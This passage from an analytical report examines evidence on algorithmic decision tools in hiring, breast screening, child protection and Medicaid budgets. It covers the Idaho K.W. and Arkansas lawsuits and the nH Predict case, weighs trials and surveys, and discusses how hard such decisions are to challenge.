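Generous marking alone would probably have led to worse hires, and there is no sign of that. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. (After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.)

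The company was hiring continuously and made an offer to anyone above a certain standard, so an extra offer for one applicant did not have to mean one fewer for someone else. But many applicants apply to several recruiters at once. Some who got a job through the AI interview would have found similar work elsewhere, so counting the extra jobs overstates the gain to applicants.

### What the interview was like for applicants

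The hiring trial is unusual because it measured part of the burden of evaluation. Applicants found the AI interview less natural than a human one but about as stressful, and they were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%) than with a human interviewer (6.0%). Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and those who had a bad experience may have been less likely to answer.

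The AI interviews also did not work for some applicants. About 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%. The average gain already accounts for these applicants because they are included in the AI group's results, but some applicants could still be worse off, such as someone who lost a chance at a job because the software crashed.

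When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This figure may overstate how many would have sought it out, because the AI called anyone who did not choose in time, explained how it worked, and asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average.

That pattern could hurt applicants if employers noticed it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the experiment's data to model how employers might respond. In the model, applicants gain from choosing their interviewer if employers ignore the choice, but weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if employers treat it as a clue to ability. In the phone interviews, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it.

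### When a correct score does harm

The four algorithms did very different jobs, so their results can't be added up into a general verdict.

| Setting | What the algorithm did | Label | How a correct result could hurt someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Summarised a family's history for workers | Removal to foster care | The family faces an intrusive investigation |
| Breast screening | Replaced most second readings and marked suspicious areas | Cancer, largely confirmed by biopsy | A woman has treatment for a harmless cancer |
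| College courses | Predicted success in a course | Success in the course | A student misses a harder course they wanted to try |
| Job interviews | Replaced the interviewer | None for applicants' quality | A fuller interview reveals a reason to reject someone |

Patients can refuse care management, so a correct need score mainly hurts those who lose their places to someone else. Breast screening is a poor guide to this problem because finding one woman's cancer does not prevent radiologists from finding another's.

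The Colorado trial is the closest match to the health-risk scores because the agency had limited capacity and the label reflected an institution's past decisions. But the Colorado teams considered every referral they received, whereas the score in the 2019 audit kept more than half of patients from being considered. The Colorado results are therefore better evidence for giving doctors a score as extra information than for letting a score decide which patients they consider.

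### People and algorithms together

The Colorado trial gives randomised evidence that workers did better with a score than without one, but only simulated evidence that they did better than the score alone. Breast screening allows a more direct comparison with an algorithm alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study that compared different ways of reading the same women's scans. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both counted as no worse than two radiologists. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so some doubt remains about how much the radiologist added.

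Whether people improve on an algorithm seems to depend on what information they have that the algorithm doesn't use. Grimon and Mills cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that combining people with an algorithm works best when the people are better at the task and know where their advantage lies. The Colorado workers had the new report and had been told in training that the score didn't include it. But extra information is not enough if people use it badly, as most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have done.

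This also makes it harder to predict what will happen when other places adopt a successful tool. Ludwig and colleagues argue that social programmes often get worse as they expand because new staff are less skilled or less committed, whereas software can run at low cost in any number of places without losing quality. This holds for the Colorado score, but the benefits there came from what trained teams did with it. Grimon and Mills mention another trial of a similar tool, in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues found some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to establish what happened to the children.

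These comparisons also become outdated quickly. The Colorado score came from a fairly simple statistical model trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014, and the Swedish trial began in 2021. A newer system that could read case notes might remove much of the workers' advantage, or it might give them better information.

### What a trial of cost scores would involve

None of the four trials compares a cost score with a need score or with doctors' own choices. A hospital could run such a trial, but the obvious design would need a very large number of patients, because most people would not get a place whichever method was used.

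Suppose a health system randomly assigns 100,000 patients, half to a cost score and half to a need score, and has 1,500 places for each group. Suppose 600 of the 1,500 places would go to different people under the two scores, and each person selected only by the need score would avoid 0.25 more hospital stays than the person they replace. The need score would then prevent 150 more stays. But if each group has about 5,000 stays a year, chance would typically produce a difference of about 100, so the trial could easily miss the benefit.

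It would be better to compare only the patients on whom the scores disagree. The hospital can run both scores on everyone beforehand, which identifies about 1,200 such patients in each group: 600 whom only the cost score would select and 600 whom only the need score would. If these sicker patients average one hospital stay a year, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 50 stays, and a benefit of 150 would stand out. (The real margin would be somewhat wider, because a few patients have many stays.)

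Adding doctors to the comparison would take more work. Without seeing either score, they would have to say which patients they would choose from the whole population, including those whose places a score would then decide. Few doctors have time to do this for thousands of people, but a hospital could ask a sample of practices, which would need to differ widely in how they refer patients.

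## Court records, case reports and surveys: losses that outcome data leave out

Trials measure outcomes after a decision, such as hospital visits, cancers and jobs. They rarely measure what people go through to be evaluated or to get a wrong decision changed, which is the burden term in the welfare formula. This burden can be heavy when a formula determines how much help a disabled person gets at home. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, in which officials have to explain under oath how their system works.

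### How Idaho set a budget

In Idaho, Medicaid pays for support at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor visits each person, usually also talks to a guardian or relative, and fills in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding, toileting and nursing. The assessor then enters the answers into a program that calculates a budget. For one claimant, the program started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Each person has to plan a year of care within the final budget.

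Until July 2011, people who thought the figure was too low could ask a team of professionals to reconsider it. Idaho then abolished this step, and many budgets fell at about the same time. The ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014), which the civil liberties organisation filed with other lawyers on behalf of the claimants, gives these figures for four of them:

| Claimant | Formula's figure | After human review | Formula's figure the next year |
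|---|---|---|---|
| C.M., 53, muscular dystrophy | $53,120 | $105,500 | $82,576 |
| R.P., 20, Asperger's syndrome | $67,990 | $99,590 | $72,333 |
| K.S., 34, Down's syndrome | $41,857 | $46,196 | $34,219 |
| Marcia S., 59, schizophrenia | $43,080 | $48,265 | $36,854 |

These are allegations, and the complaint features people who lost money. But they show that the formula did not cause all the losses by itself. For C.M. and R.P., the formula's second figure was higher than its first, and their budgets fell because nobody raised the second figure as they had the first. For K.S. and Marcia S., the formula's own figure also fell. These losses are measured against a formula that people could overrule, so comparing the formula with unaided human judgement would miss the change that mattered most to C.M.

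Another claimant, K.W., was a 30-year-old with severe epilepsy whose doctors said he needed constant monitoring. According to the complaint, a hearing officer had already reversed one cut and restored his budget to $102,380, because the only alternative was a more expensive institution. The next year the formula set his budget at $72,149, and he had to challenge the cut again.

### What the Idaho court found

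Idaho started with 3,512 participants' records to build the formula, but the software could use only 733 of them, about a fifth. Officials threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody or contained impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. One region of the state was substantially underrepresented in the records that remained.

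The state replied that the sample was still large enough, and that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that an average can look adequate even when hundreds of people have too little. State officials had estimated that the formula gave an inadequate budget to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but they had never checked the actual number.

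The decision also reports that reviewers raised 62% of the formula's budgets that they reconsidered. That rate can't be applied to all participants, because those who already had enough money had little reason to ask for a review. A reviewer's decision to award more also doesn't prove that the formula's figure was too low. But the increases show that removing the reviewers was likely to cost some people a lot of money.

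Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. However, he rejected a claim that the state's budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities. He also declined to rule that the cuts put any particular claimant at serious risk of ending up in an institution, because the claimants' conditions and alternatives differed too much. The US District Court for the District of Idaho therefore found the procedure unlawful without measuring its effect on anyone's health.

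### What it took to object

The ACLU of Idaho alleged that the state at first called its formula a "trade secret". People who appealed could see the assessor's answers and the resulting budget, but not how the answers led to the budget. One hearing officer told the guardian of Breann Mullic, a claimant, that if the department had entered the right information, the officer "may not change" the resulting budget.

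The court also found serious problems with appeals. An appeal began with one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined this phrase, so the manager who testified used her own judgement. People who lost at this stage got no explanation. To go further, they had to collect medical reports, persuade witnesses to testify and sit through a hearing of two to four hours. A service coordinator who had helped with appeals testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

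About 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked the manager how the department made sure that such people's appeals got filed if nobody volunteered to help, she said, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Claimants could not easily check their assessments for simple mistakes. The assessor copied scores by hand from an assessment booklet of about 20 pages onto worksheets and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher held the copyright and wanted to keep it confidential.

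Winmill ordered the state to define "health and safety" in writing, find a committed helper for each person before confirming a cut, let people use the booklet in appeals, and test the formula regularly. He also held that people who lost the first review must get reasons. A settlement that became the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the formulas.

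The claimants' burden continued after they won in court. As of November 2025, the state still had not put a new system in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The parties had hoped to have one by 2019, and the state also missed a later deadline of June 2022. The publisher of the replacement assessment the state had chosen would not release the user's manual, and it stopped working with Idaho after the court sided with the claimants. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the state in contempt, though he acknowledged its serious efforts and called its main defence "a close call". A document submitted to the Idaho Legislature (2026) emphasises instead that the claimants' lawyers raised new concerns shortly before the planned 2022 launch.

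The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that, in the meantime, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have had since July 2011. The department also pays trained helpers to assist with appeals. A researcher who compared budgets before and after the formula might therefore find little or no loss today. But the comparison would leave out the lawsuit, which began in January 2012, and its legal fees, which came to $400,234 for the first four years alone.

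### Arkansas replaces its nurses

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid got with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on an assessment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

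Seven of them, including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts for these claimants. The court agreed that they faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, but it did not make a final ruling on how well the algorithm measured need.

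In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public adequate notice (Associated Press, 2018). He would presumably have ruled the same way if the formula had been accurate. The state adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held the state in contempt, but its supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

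The state could not go back to the nurses either. A federal Medicaid official told it that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state abandoned the algorithm about three years after introducing it, as Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues note in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

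It is hard to tell how many people the algorithm left worse off. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that around 100 people came to the organisation's lawyers in a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours of care and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. But they were only about 1% of the people in the programme, and people whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer. The state had published no data on who gained and who lost, and senior officials had testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

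Even the total number of hours would not show how much people were harmed. If half the participants gained two hours a week and half lost six, the average loss would be two hours. The harm could be much greater than that average suggests if those who lost hours were people who can't get out of bed alone, as Legal Aid's clients seem to indicate, or smaller if some people had been getting more help than they needed.

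Cases like these show clearly how a system fails. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes an assessor deciding whether someone qualified for a caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. One such case proves that the form can go wrong in this way and suggests how to fix it. It doesn't show how many other people the form misjudged, or whether a nurse would have made fewer mistakes.

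Collecting more cases doesn't necessarily show how often algorithms fail. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms, 24 of which organisations had abandoned, but they chose algorithms that critics had campaigned against.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most prominent case about private insurance involves UnitedHealth Group, which also sold the cost score examined in the 2019 audit. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. One of UnitedHealth's subsidiaries used a tool called nH Predict to estimate, from records of earlier patients, how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or similar facility.

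In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died alleged that the insurer used these predictions to override doctors. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying while his doctors thought he still needed care, and his family paid about $150,000 for his care over the following year.

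The families also alleged that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Many reports have wrongly treated the first figure as the error rate for all refusals. Out of 10,000 refusals, the alleged figures would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals that nobody had checked. This is another form of the selective labels problem. Most of the unchecked refusals could be correct if people appeal only when the mistake is obvious, but most could be wrong if sick and exhausted people give up whatever the merits of their case.

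UnitedHealth answered that the tool does not make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It said the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue their claims for breach of contract, partly because the plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the tool had decided anyone's coverage or whether its predictions were wrong.

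### Who may refuse care

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In guidance from February 2024, Medicare officials explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but can't end a patient's nursing-home care just because an algorithm predicted a shorter stay.

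Some states have rules for other insurance. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An algorithm may still help sort requests.

These rules cover refusals of care that a patient or doctor has requested. A patient can be left out of a care management programme without being refused anything, because nobody has made a request. The patients below the 55th percentile in the 2019 audit would therefore probably gain little from these rules.

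A rule that a human must decide also helps only to the extent that the human has the time and authority to do so. Idaho's hearing officers, for example, could not change a budget. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a pattern in which companies sell a tool by promising full automation, then point to the fine print about human decisions when errors come to light.

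### What people say and what they choose

Surveys generally find that people are wary of algorithms in health care and want a doctor to stay in charge. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 American adults. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. Of these, 58% had a positive view of AI in health care, but 73% preferred decisions led by a doctor, even if these were slightly less accurate.

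Both surveys were conducted in 2023, when far fewer people had used a capable AI system. Their questions were also about AI in general, and a person's opinion of AI might differ from their opinion of a score that reminds a doctor to call them or a formula that cuts their care.

Experiments can isolate the effect of mentioning AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis and colleagues (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors that differed only in whether they said the doctor used AI, and for what purpose. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The experiment is better evidence than a general question about trust, but the participants weren't choosing a real doctor.

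People's actual choices can differ from their survey answers. In the hiring trial in the Philippines, 78% of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. This conflicts with Narayanan's view that automated assessments demean applicants for jobs such as call centre work even when the tools aren't biased. But Narayanan mainly criticises recorded video interviews and computer games, and an AI that holds a conversation may feel less insulting.

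The job applicants also had less to fear, because a recruiter still made the final decision and they could apply elsewhere. Disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas had one state agency, and the algorithm could take away help they already relied on. One person in Arkansas asked, in a letter described by Johnson and colleagues, for the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Neither the hiring trial nor this one letter shows whether most disabled people in that position would choose the algorithm or the nurses.

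### Are such decisions legitimate?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that the problem goes beyond a few badly built systems. They examine "predictive optimization", by which they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about the person on that basis. They identify seven recurring failures, which cover the following:

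- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show whom the help would benefit.
- The label differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The training data differ from the people the system is used on.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't fix the inequalities behind differences between groups.
- People can't effectively contest the decision.
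- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They looked for these failures in eight widely used systems, including Impact Pro, the cost score in the 2019 audit. For Impact Pro, they found concrete evidence of two failures, the wrong label and unrepresentative data, and partial evidence of the other five. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the developers and the organisations using them show otherwise.

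Their point about contesting decisions is partly about staff time. To challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation, access to their data and someone with the power to correct mistakes. Providing these takes up staff time that automation was supposed to save. Suppose a system saves ten minutes of a professional's time on each of 1,000 cases, or about 167 hours. If 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes four hours, the appeals take 200 hours, more than the system saved. If only 0.2% appeal, they take eight hours. A system can therefore look efficient because appealing is too hard, and this harms the people who never get a mistake corrected.

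This argument is persuasive where decisions are important and mistakes are common, but it also applies beyond machine learning. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies rules written by hand, such as many systems for deciding who gets welfare benefits, yet people can find such software just as hard to challenge. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about older kinds of automation.

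The gains from a system may still outweigh the seven failures. The Colorado child protection score had a flawed label, but children seem to have come to less harm when workers could see the score. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting developers rebut the presumption with evidence, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. A randomised trial seems like the right way to test whether a system helps people, but it would not show that the people the system misjudges have a fair way to object.

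Narayanan instead objects that researchers pay too much attention to comparisons between groups. Even if a score for predicting crime treated Black and white defendants identically, we could still ask whether a court should jail anyone for something they have not yet done, or on the basis of a number they can't challenge. Comparing defendants can't answer these questions, because they are about what the state owes to every defendant.

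The same applies to the 2019 audit. Even if a new score removed the gap in illness between Black and white patients, more than half of all patients would still be screened out without a doctor considering them, and none of them would learn why. Whether that wrongs them depends on what they are owed. In the Idaho case, an appeals court held that people have a property interest in their Medicaid benefits, so the state can't reduce those benefits without a fair procedure. A patient probably has no similar right to a place in a voluntary care management programme, and requiring a hearing for each of the thousands of patients a hospital doesn't call would be strange.

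### Are people any easier to challenge?

The same objections apply to human evaluators, who are also opaque, inconsistent and hard to appeal against. There is plenty of evidence for this. For example, Boston practices with similar patients had very different referral rates. A patient at a practice that referred few people had no score to dispute and no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong.

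Barocas and colleagues reject the reply that humans are also "black boxes". They argue that an algorithm should be compared with an institution, not with one person's private judgement. Institutions have rules, reasons and appeals because individual people are biased and hard to understand, and an algorithm that takes over an institution's work should meet the same requirements. A person can also notice something that the form has no box for, as a nurse assessing an amputee presumably would.

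This is convincing where those protections exist, but often they don't. In Idaho, several of the worst problems came from people: a manager applied an unwritten standard, the department gave no reasons, and assessors could add up scores wrongly. Once the state had to disclose the formula, experts for both sides could examine it and argue about the data. Examining the judgement of dozens of nurses in that way would be much harder. Similarly, the 2019 audit was possible because the algorithm had left a score for every patient.

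The remedies in Idaho, which included written standards, reasons for decisions and someone to help with appeals, would also help a person whose hours were cut by a nurse rather than an algorithm. They cost money that could pay for care, and Narayanan notes that researchers have rarely tried to measure the cost of human involvement in such systems. A trial could record how many hours staff, patients and relatives spend on forms and appeals under each method, and how many mistakes this work corrects.
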